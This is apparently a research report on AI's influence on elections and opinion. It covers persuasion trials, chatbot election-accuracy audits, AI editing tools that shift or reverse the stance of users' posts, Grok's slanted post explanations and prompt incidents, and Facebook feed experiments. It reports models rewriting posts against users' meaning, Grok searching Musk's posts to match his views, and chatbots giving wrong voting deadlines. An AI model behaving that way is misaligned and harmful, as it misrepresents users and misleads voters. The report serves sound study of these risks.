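In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts the trial results showing that the models are persuasive, but argues that deeply held political beliefs remain hard to shift and that persuasive messages still have to compete for attention. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will erode trust in them. People might conclude that AI has corrupted an election even if it barely affected the result.

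The sceptics' evidence is more useful for understanding 2024 than for predicting later elections, because much of it concerns advertisements, deepfakes and false stories, and because their argument about reach depends on habits that are changing. The replies to the sceptics are also incomplete, because none of the trials measured how many voters would have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot without being paid.

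### Whether labels reduce the effect

AI might be less persuasive if people discounted arguments they knew came from a machine. Many proposed rules rely on this assumption, and the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the assumption with 1,601 Americans in July 2024.

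Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points after reading. The study had no control group that read nothing, so this rise is weaker evidence for the size of the effect than results from trials with control groups. The comparison between labels is randomised, however, and nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

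The AI label made almost no difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the label than without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more, so a label could have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and they tested factual written messages. A label might matter more on abortion, or for a message that claims to tell a personal story. But the *Nature* trials are consistent with the labelling study, since participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and their views still shifted. Warning people about biased writing assistants also didn't reduce the assistants' effect.

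### What the midterm audits measured

The midterm audits used a different method from the persuasion trials. Auditors asked chatbots the questions a voter might ask and counted the mistakes in the answers, without involving any voters.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which researches democracy, had the consultancy Dewey Square Group test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions covered voting rules, candidates, their policies and likely winners. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained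 a clear error or a misleading claim.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Three-quarters of the clear errors came from Claude and Copilot. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When a tester asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Differences that persist across many questions suggest a stable feature of each product, but the audit can't show whether the cause is old training data, poor web searches or something else.

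The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5% of the chatbot answers it evaluated and problems with citations in 34.7%. The chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about elections, even when the testers insisted on them, but most did poorly at recognising AI-generated images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six models with 2,400 questions and answers covering ten states. It checked accuracy, sources and whether information was current, and found an average gap of 16% between English and Spanish on some general questions, according to Mundo Now. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found an error in almost 40% of answers from eight models.

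These figures range from 5% to 40%, but they aren't directly comparable because the auditors asked different questions and may have set different thresholds for an error. Length also matters when an auditor counts answers with "at least one" error. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong. An answer with three claims then has about a 6% chance of containing a mistake, while an answer with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. A chatbot that gave longer answers would therefore look far worse even if its claims were just as accurate.

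Test results can also depend on when the test is run. In late October, AFP fact-checkers debunked a video, probably altered with AI, in which a former student seemed to accuse the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about the accusation, AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated it. AFP tested the tools again after the claim had been widely debunked, and the tools cited the fact-checkers instead. The false answer was incidental, since it disappeared on retesting. But a tendency to repeat new falsehoods before fact-checks appear could still be structural, and auditors could check for it by testing many new claims.

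### The dispute over the interface

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the audit by Innovating for the Public Good. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told NPR that the auditors had run part of their research through an application programming interface (API), so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. An API lets a program send questions directly to a model, which makes it easy to ask thousands under the same conditions. Most voters use a website or an app, where the company may add a system prompt, web searches or on-screen notices. The auditors replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on its website and found them comparable.

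Companies made the same objection in 2024, when election officials and researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate. According to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*, Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used a version for developers. Google also pointed out that the testers had not used its consumer app. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) acknowledged that the API does not exactly reproduce how people use chatbots, but called it one way to evaluate their answers.

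Both sides in 2026 could be right. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists the main companies' election safeguards. Anthropic's include a banner that directs Claude users to TurboVote, a voting guide. If the banner appears above a wrong deadline, the answer may be just as wrong as it is through the API, but the voter has a link to the right date. Comparing the two sets of answers would then show no difference, while comparing what voters did next might. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how well any of the safeguards work.

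The auditors could settle the question by publishing their comparison, with the number of questions, the dates and the error rate for each interface. The internal check is some evidence against Anthropic's objection, but a reader can't tell from a summary how large a difference the check could have missed. The API results would still matter even if the website were more accurate, because other companies use APIs to build products on the same models.

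### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

A chatbot's error rate measures only how often its answers are wrong. To estimate how those errors affected an election, researchers would also need to know how many voters asked, how many believed the answer, how many acted on it without checking, and what they would have done otherwise.

Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot how to vote and 5.9% of them, or 5,900, receive an answer that could mislead them. If one in ten of those people relies on the answer and misses the vote as a result, 590 votes are lost. If those voters would have split 55 to 45 between two candidates, the candidate they favored loses a net 59 votes. Every step after the 5.9% is an assumption, and the result could easily be ten times larger or smaller. The 5.9% itself is based on the auditors' questions, which voters may ask more or less often than the auditors did.

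A missed deadline would also reduce turnout without changing anyone's opinion. The audits count errors whichever side they help, so they don't measure slant. Errors could still affect one side more if its supporters relied more on chatbots, or if the answers were worse in their language. The gap between English and Spanish is relevant here, but it was measured on test questions and doesn't show how many voters were misled.

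Voters may be poor at catching the errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. But the alternative to a chatbot is often a web search, which also returns mistakes. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself. The harm from a chatbot's errors is the difference between its errors and those of a search, and the published error rates don't include that comparison.

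A direct test would randomly send voters to either a chatbot or an official election site, then compare the two groups' turnout records. Researchers would have trouble justifying this because they would be sending some voters to a source they knew was wrong about deadlines.

### Estimating belief change from transcripts

If software could estimate from a transcript how far a user's opinion had moved, a company could monitor its chatbot's influence more cheaply than by surveying users. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing, loneliness and online privacy. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before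 and after the conversation.

The researchers first tried existing tools for detecting manipulation, but most of the tools' scores barely correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Detectors can flag manipulative language that doesn't change a belief and miss gentle steering that does.

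The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, which is well above chance, but even the highest figure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. The models' typical error was 20 to 22 points. Always guessing the average shift would have done nearly as well, because the actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Giving the models participants' demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

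Errors for individuals would matter less if a company only wanted the average over millions of conversations, because random errors cancel out, but consistent errors would still bias the average. Without the personal details, GPT-4o underestimated the shift by 1.3 points on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8. Those errors are about as large as the 1.9-point effect that remained months after the persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. DeepSeek's average error was close to zero, but nobody would know in advance whether that would hold for conversations about elections.

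Predictions were least accurate when the chatbot used personal information to steer people towards something good for them. The researchers suggest that subtler influence is harder to predict, which would make a mild political slant in an ordinary product harder to detect. Estimates from transcripts also lack a control group, so even a perfect estimate of the change during a conversation would not show how much of it the chatbot's slant caused.

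Better predictions would also help people who want to persuade. For the *Science* trials, researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict belief change, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported Hackenburg and colleagues' work, does not let them share most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects on opinion could be used to train such systems.

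## AI tools that rewrite and explain social media posts

Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion trials, tools that polish or explain social media posts aren't told which side to argue for, but they can still change which side a post seems to take. Many people also use them to write or read posts. LinkedIn has offered a button to improve users' drafts, and X has one called "Explain this post", which prompts Grok to write a few lines of background on someone else's post.

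Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute examined both kinds of tool in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*.

### How an edit changes a post's stance

The study used texts that people had already labelled as for or against something. Some were Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The others were single sentences from websites about subjects such as gun control, the death penalty, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Together the two collections covered 13 topics. The researchers asked nine language models to improve the posts and turn the sentences into new posts. Eight of the models were open-weight, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model.

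A system prompt told every model to keep the user's "voice and meaning". The researchers also worded each request in three ways (for posts, these were "improve this", "make it more engaging" and "write a more polished version") and collected five answers to each wording, so that no result would depend on a single phrasing or answer.

To score a text, the researchers used software that converts writing into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared those numbers with the averages for texts in favour and texts against to get a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five classifiers scored each text this way, and the more accurate ones were given more weight. Their combined result matched the human label for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the website sentences.

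The bias of an edit is the post's new score minus its old one. One Twitter user wrote, with the hashtag #feminist, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly. The post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, rewrote it as a proud declaration of support for equality, which scored 0.965, a bias of 0.261 towards feminism.

Models from different companies tended to push the same way. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the team's own announcement (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the edits favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

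Some edits reversed the post's stance. One user mocked the alarm over ice cracking in summer and called climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, rewrote the post as a warning about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction. The table shows how often two of the nine models reversed a post's stance in each direction.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
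|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, reversed the stance of posts against feminism about 145 times as often as posts in favour of it. If the models had been careless, they would have reversed posts in both directions at similar rates. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts, but it leaned the same way as Gemma on every topic in the table except atheism. An editing tool built on Luna would probably have a milder slant than one built on Gemma.

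The researchers left these reversals out of their main analysis because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Most reversals followed the direction of the model's bias, so leaving them out makes the average bias look smaller. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they included the reversals.

The scores are the weaker part of this evidence. The classifiers were trained to recognize support and opposition in rough, human-written texts, and they may score smooth, upbeat prose as support. Gemma's edits raised the scores of posts about both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is easier to explain by a habit of sounding positive than by a party preference. Positivity can't explain everything, though, because about a fifth of the arguments for the death penalty came out as arguments against it.

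The researchers also checked that the scores reflect political leaning by starting Gemma's system prompt with a sentence such as "You lean conservative" or "You strongly support liberal views". The bias shifted in the expected direction. On abortion, it weakened and then reversed as the sentence became more conservative. They recommend repeating the work with human readers to find out whether people see the same tilt as the classifiers.

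Nobody has tested LinkedIn's button in this way, and LinkedIn has since replaced it with a proofreader. Any effect on opinion also depends on whether people accept the edits. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study rarely edited the AI version of their paragraph, so many slanted posts would probably be published unchanged.

### What opinion questionnaires miss

The usual way to measure a model's politics is to ask for its opinions. The researchers also did this. They had each model complete a statement that began with the topic and the words "I believe that", and scored the result with the same classifiers. The correlation between a model's stated opinion on a topic and the bias of its edits on that topic was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

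The models made favourable statements about atheism when asked, but made atheists' posts less atheistic when editing them. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire would have warned about a slant towards atheism and missed the slant against it in the edits users would see.

A questionnaire about a model's political views can't show whether the model changes the stance of posts it edits, because it includes no text to edit. Answering questions is also a different skill from editing, so a company can train a model to give careful, balanced answers to "What do you think about gun control?" without affecting how the model rewrites a gun owner's angry post. The training might even hide the problem, because the model would pass the test that most people think of running. An audit of an editing tool therefore needs texts from both sides, a record of each text's original stance, and enough edits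 to distinguish a consistent shift from random variation.

### From edited posts to a shifted average

A biased edit reaches a writer's followers, who may change their views a little, write posts of their own and use the same tool. The researchers modelled this with an established formula for how opinions spread, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which other researchers have tested on human groups without AI. Each person i has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and updates it in every round t:

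xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

The first term is the pull of the person's original opinion, xᵢ(0), weighted by their stubbornness, λ (lambda). The second term is the pull of the people they follow, where Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i and the weights for each person add up to 1. The function f represents the AI tool, which changes the opinion a post expresses before anyone else reads it. Without AI, f does not change the opinion.

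In the simplest version, the tool moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point:

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion that the tool leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.70, a post that expresses an opinion of 0.45 comes out as 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.50, a one-off bias of 0.05. The researchers compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes its opinion and has some influence over everyone.

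Suppose that the average person starts at 0.45, slightly against a policy, and that everyone uses this tool and has a stubbornness of 0.3. After one round, the average is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.485. In the next round people write from 0.485, the tool lifts that to 0.528, and the average reaches 0.505. Each gain is smaller than the last. The average stops moving when another round would change nothing, which happens at the value a that satisfies

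a = λ · a₀ + (1 − λ) · (m · a + (1 − m) · ν)

where a₀ is the starting average. Rearranging this equation gives the total shift:

a − a₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The fraction is the amplification factor. This simple form holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence as they receive. The table shows the results for the example, with m = 0.8 and a one-off bias of 0.05.

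| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Total shift | Final average, starting from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The same tool with the same bias can leave a population that slightly opposed the policy clearly supporting it, barely supporting it, or still opposing it, depending on how stubborn people are (λ). With m at 0.8, the network amplifies the bias when λ is below about 0.44 and dampens it above that. Nobody has measured this stubbornness for users of X or LinkedIn.

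Low values of λ look implausible if a round is short. At λ = 0.3, a person with an opinion of 0.45 whose contacts average 0.75 would move to 0.66 in one round, a shift of 21 points on a 100-point scale. That is well above the shift Hackenburg and colleagues' AI achieved in a conversation designed to persuade. But a round in the model has no fixed length. If it stands for a year of reading friends' posts, 21 points might be reasonable, and the shift in the table would take several years.

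The model also predicts that if the platform removes the tool, average opinion will drift back to where it would have been without AI, because original opinions never change in the model. A platform could test this by switching the tool off in some regions and surveying users there and elsewhere. If the averages didn't diverge, either the bias was too weak to matter or the model's assumptions about opinion are wrong.

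For a more realistic version, the researchers ran simulations on a real map of who followed whom among 81,306 Twitter accounts. In place of the straight-line formula, they used the changes that Gemma had made to posts in the editing test. They varied how stubborn the users were and how many began in favour, and assumed in the main comparison that 60% of them always used the tool. The average moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and the effect was largest where the two camps were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one. The maximum multiple, 8.9 times the average one-off bias, came from the most extreme setting. (An earlier version of the paper put it at 9.2.)

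The amplification factor of 8.9 is a multiple of the one-off bias, not a measure of how far opinion moved. If the one-off bias is 0.005, for instance, a factor of 8.9 produces a shift of less than 0.05. In the simple version of the model, the factor can never exceed 1 / (1 − m), so large factors are possible only when m is close to 1, meaning that each edit changes a post very little. A factor of 8.9 requires m to be above about 0.89.

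The researchers ran the same simulations on maps of Facebook and Google Plus and got similar results. They also tried a variant in which people used the tool less as their views became firmer, and the average opinion still moved towards the AI's side. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one network or one simplification, but it still rests on the assumption that real people update their opinions as the formula does. The model also leaves out the tool's effect on the writer, which Jakesch and colleagues found, and any tendency of readers to discount posts that sound machine-made.

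Press coverage tended to drop these conditions. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) states, "Across millions of edits, those nudges can move opinion", but no human read an edited post in this study, and the edits moved opinion only in a simulation. The researchers call for a large user study on a real platform.

### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

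The editing test used ordinary models with instructions the researchers wrote. To test whether a platform's own choices could create a slant, the researchers rebuilt Grok's "Explain this post" feature from the template that its developer, xAI, publishes. They used abortion posts from the same Twitter collection, keeping only those still online and allowing one per account, which left 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against.

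The researchers sent each of the 78 posts to a version of Grok 4.1 through xAI's programming interface, with web search and X search switched on. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time. Because its answers vary, the researchers ran every request five times, which produced 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral, using 15 labelled examples as a guide.

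For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For anti-abortion posts, most of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The estimated difference between the two rates of support, called the support bias, was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), meaning that Grok's claims supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often. The gap in how often the claims contradicted the posts was much smaller, at 0.04.

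The template contains four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed them one at a time and reran the test. The largest difference came from removing the third, which tells Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and to remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular views.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28. No other guideline significantly increased both the support bias and the tendency to contradict posts in favour of abortion rights.

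One sentence therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the slant. Without that sentence, the researchers found no statistically significant bias, but 78 posts are too few to rule out a remaining lean of a few percentage points. The number of claims overstates the evidence, because 15 claims about the same post provide much less information than 15 claims about different posts. The researchers' statistical model allowed for this, which is why the intervals are wide.

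Removing the sentence also addresses two objections to the original comparison. Anti-abortion posts might differ in kind from the others, for example by making more factual claims that Grok could restate, and GPT-5.4 might be too quick to label a statement about foetal development as anti-abortion. Either problem would inflate the 0.24. But the posts and the judge were the same with and without the sentence, so any constant bias from either would largely cancel out, which makes the 0.20 more trustworthy than the 0.24.

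The test does not show which words in the guideline caused the effect, because the researchers deleted all of it, including the words "truthful", "based" and "objective". Both Wachter and colleagues and the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* attribute the effect to the phrase about challenging mainstream narratives, but deleting each phrase separately would be a better test. It is also unclear why the instruction favours one side. To challenge a mainstream narrative, a model must identify which narrative is mainstream from its training or the pages it finds, so the same sentence might favour the other side in another company's model.

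The audit covers the first of the four links from cause to opinion well, but only for one topic and one kind of post. The posts date from 2016, and Grok may explain a current argument differently. The researchers queried a reconstruction of the feature rather than the button on X, which could use another version of the model or add material missing from the template. Nobody measured whether readers of the explanations changed their minds.

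Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Asking Grok* that earlier researchers mostly studied how accurate AI assistants are, and that little is known about how people interact with them. They collected 169,137 posts involving Grok on X, which shows that people bring it into their conversations, but only X knows how many people press "Explain this post" under a post about abortion.

### Published prompts and the prompts in use

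The researchers could remove a line from Grok's instructions because xAI had been publishing them for about a year. It started doing so after an incident on May 14, 2025, when Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, even in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

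xAI put out the statement on May 16, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for another episode that February, in which Grok briefly censored some sources.

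xAI's admission is strong evidence that an instruction tilted Grok's output when the chatbot brought up white genocide in conversations. However, *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose how someone had changed the model. Grok gave its own account of the instruction, but a language model can invent such an account. Outsiders therefore couldn't rerun the faulty version, and nobody measured its effect on readers. The influence ended when xAI corrected the prompt.

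Users noticed the May change because Grok's replies were obviously off topic. The slant in "Explain this post" is much harder to see because each claim is on topic. A reader sees three claims under one post and can't tell what Grok would have written under a post from the other side. The instruction also seems to have lasted. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, the prompt that xAI published in May 2025 already included an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. If that line stayed in place until the 2026 audit, the cause was present for about a year. That makes the slant a good candidate for structural influence, although the researchers measured its effect only once.

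Publishing a prompt helps with attribution only if the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's instructions to tell it to treat media viewpoints as biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported complaints about that change. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the published prompts and guessed that this line and another telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims had caused the posts.

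xAI then ran its own ablations and blamed different lines. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post and to reply like a human. Willison found that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, he concluded, and he urged the company to make updates automatic. An outsider who had removed the published lines one by one in July would have been testing the wrong text.

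Even a complete prompt can fail to explain what a system does. Willison found that Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, though no published line called for this. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and then looked for what the company or Musk had said so as to match it. The company then added a line instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis. Willison also cites the programmer Ian Bicking's observation that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into racism. If so, the July instructions brought out a tendency that training had created or failed to remove.

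Prompts are still the easiest part of a system to test from outside. "Explain this post" has not had the kind of check that the midterm auditors ran on Claude, which compared the programming interface with the product. A tester could press the real button under the same 78 posts and classify the claims in the same way. A close match would be good evidence that X was using the published template with a similar model. A poor match would at least show that some other factor was affecting the output.

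### Telling slant from ordinary variation between wordings

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same, so a test that alters an instruction will nearly always find some difference. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with medical exam questions. Switching the patient's gender in 919 case descriptions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of them, while paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was indistinguishable from chance, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

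Their remedy is to compare the targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the words. For each prompt, they measure how far each change moves the model's answer and subtract the paraphrase's effect from the edit's. If the average difference is clearly above zero, the targeted edit had more effect than a paraphrase of similar size. They applied this method to an earlier study, which had reported that models' medical decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. If each test used the conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

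Some bias remains under this method. When the researchers had models guess people's occupations from short biographies, they found a small but clear gender bias in a consistent direction. Consistent direction separates slant from noise. If rewording an instruction changes 150 answers out of 1,000, with 75 moving left and 75 moving right, the model is unstable but not slanted. If 140 move left and 10 move right, it is slanted. The 14.9% figure can't distinguish these cases because it counts every change equally, whatever its direction.

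The editing test does well by this standard because its reversals were overwhelmingly in one direction across three wordings of the request. A New York Times test of Grok is harder to judge. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

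If that means 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, 35 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence of a slant. The pattern by subject is better evidence, because random changes would not be expected to divide by subject. The moves to the right were mostly on government and the economy, while those to the left were mostly on social issues, including abortion. Grok's explanations a year later, by contrast, had an anti-abortion slant. The two tests used different tasks and probably different versions of Grok, but the contrast is another reason not to infer how a tool explains posts from how it answers a questionnaire.

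The Grok audit has a partial baseline because it also tested removing each of the other three guidelines, and none of those removals had the same effect on both biases. But those guidelines also affect the claims. The first made them more neutral, for example, and the fourth, about citing scientific studies, made them less neutral. Removing them is therefore not the kind of harmless edit that Yang and colleagues recommend.

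A fuller test would reword the third guideline several times without changing its meaning, then replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the slant survived every rewording but disappeared with the irrelevant sentence, the guideline's meaning would be the cause, rather than its wording. The original audit needed 390 requests for each version of the prompt, so ten rewordings and one replacement would take 4,290.

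## Feed algorithms on Facebook and X, and what to compare them with

Social media companies use feed algorithms to choose which posts each person sees and in what order. The algorithms predict which posts a user will read, like or share, and put those at the top. Before the companies introduced them, people saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, which researchers call a chronological feed. A feed algorithm can influence opinion by showing people more posts from one side, even though it produces no text, unlike the tools that rewrite or explain posts. Researchers have tried to measure this influence by switching the algorithm off for some users and, more recently, switching it on.

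### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and 16 other academics joined researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test how the platforms affected their users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In one experiment, the team gave a random subset of consenting users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, while the others kept the algorithmic feed. *Science* published the results in July 2023.

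With the chronological feed, the share of political posts rose, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell, and the share from untrustworthy sources almost doubled from a base of less than 3%, Guess told Grossmann (2023) in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. People also spent 21% less time on Facebook, compared with the 8% drop that Eckles (2023) had expected in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of a different order of posts and less use of Facebook.

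Political attitudes hardly changed. According to Cunningham (2023), the effect on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the few detectable effects was a drop of 0.035 standard deviations in knowledge of the news.

Related experiments in the same project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds also reduced their knowledge of the news without detectably changing their attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

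### How much the null result rules out

Cunningham complains that public discussion was mostly about whether the changes "had an effect", and rarely about how large an effect the experiments could have detected. For affective polarization, Guess and his colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.032 standard deviations. By the formula in the first section of this report, detecting an effect that small takes about 15,300 people per group, so this was a sensitive test by the standards of the field.

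The Facebook experiment may still not have been sensitive enough to answer the question. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. Suppose Facebook's algorithm had caused the entire rise, and switching it off stopped any further increase without reversing what had already happened. The average participant answered the survey after about a month and a half, when the two groups would have differed by about 0.003 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of what the experiment could detect.

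Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect on polarization is 10 or 20 times as large as the effects such experiments measure. The experiments changed one person's feed but not those of their friends and family, were short, and took place after Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content. He still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries show no consistent rise.

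Ranking may also affect what people write. If angry posts get more attention, people have a reason to write more of them, and someone who switches to a chronological feed will still see them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls this a "general equilibrium" effect and notes that the Meta experiment did not cover it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person and are poorly suited to a whole society's polarization. On this view, a larger sample would not have solved the problem, because the control and treatment groups were using the same Facebook.

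### Changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, or temporary emergency changes to the news feed, around the 2020 election, which the *Science* paper had not reported. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's "break glass" measures*, they were meant to slow the spread of viral content and moderate more inflammatory posts. The public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what each one did.

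The emergency measures matter because the algorithmic feed was the experiment's control condition. Guess and his colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news links on Facebook and found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop, and reduced the share throughout the experiment in the algorithmic feed alone, the untrustworthy share under the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% (1 − 0.591 / 0.76).

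That calculation probably overstates the correction. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the low period in Bagchi and colleagues' data began on November 3, about 40 days into the 90-day experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

This criticism applies less to the null result on attitudes than to the result on misinformation. The average survey response came around the first week of November, so much of the feed use that could have affected it came before the drop in the data. But some emergency measures may have started earlier. If they made the algorithmic feed calmer, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed an effect of the ordinary one.

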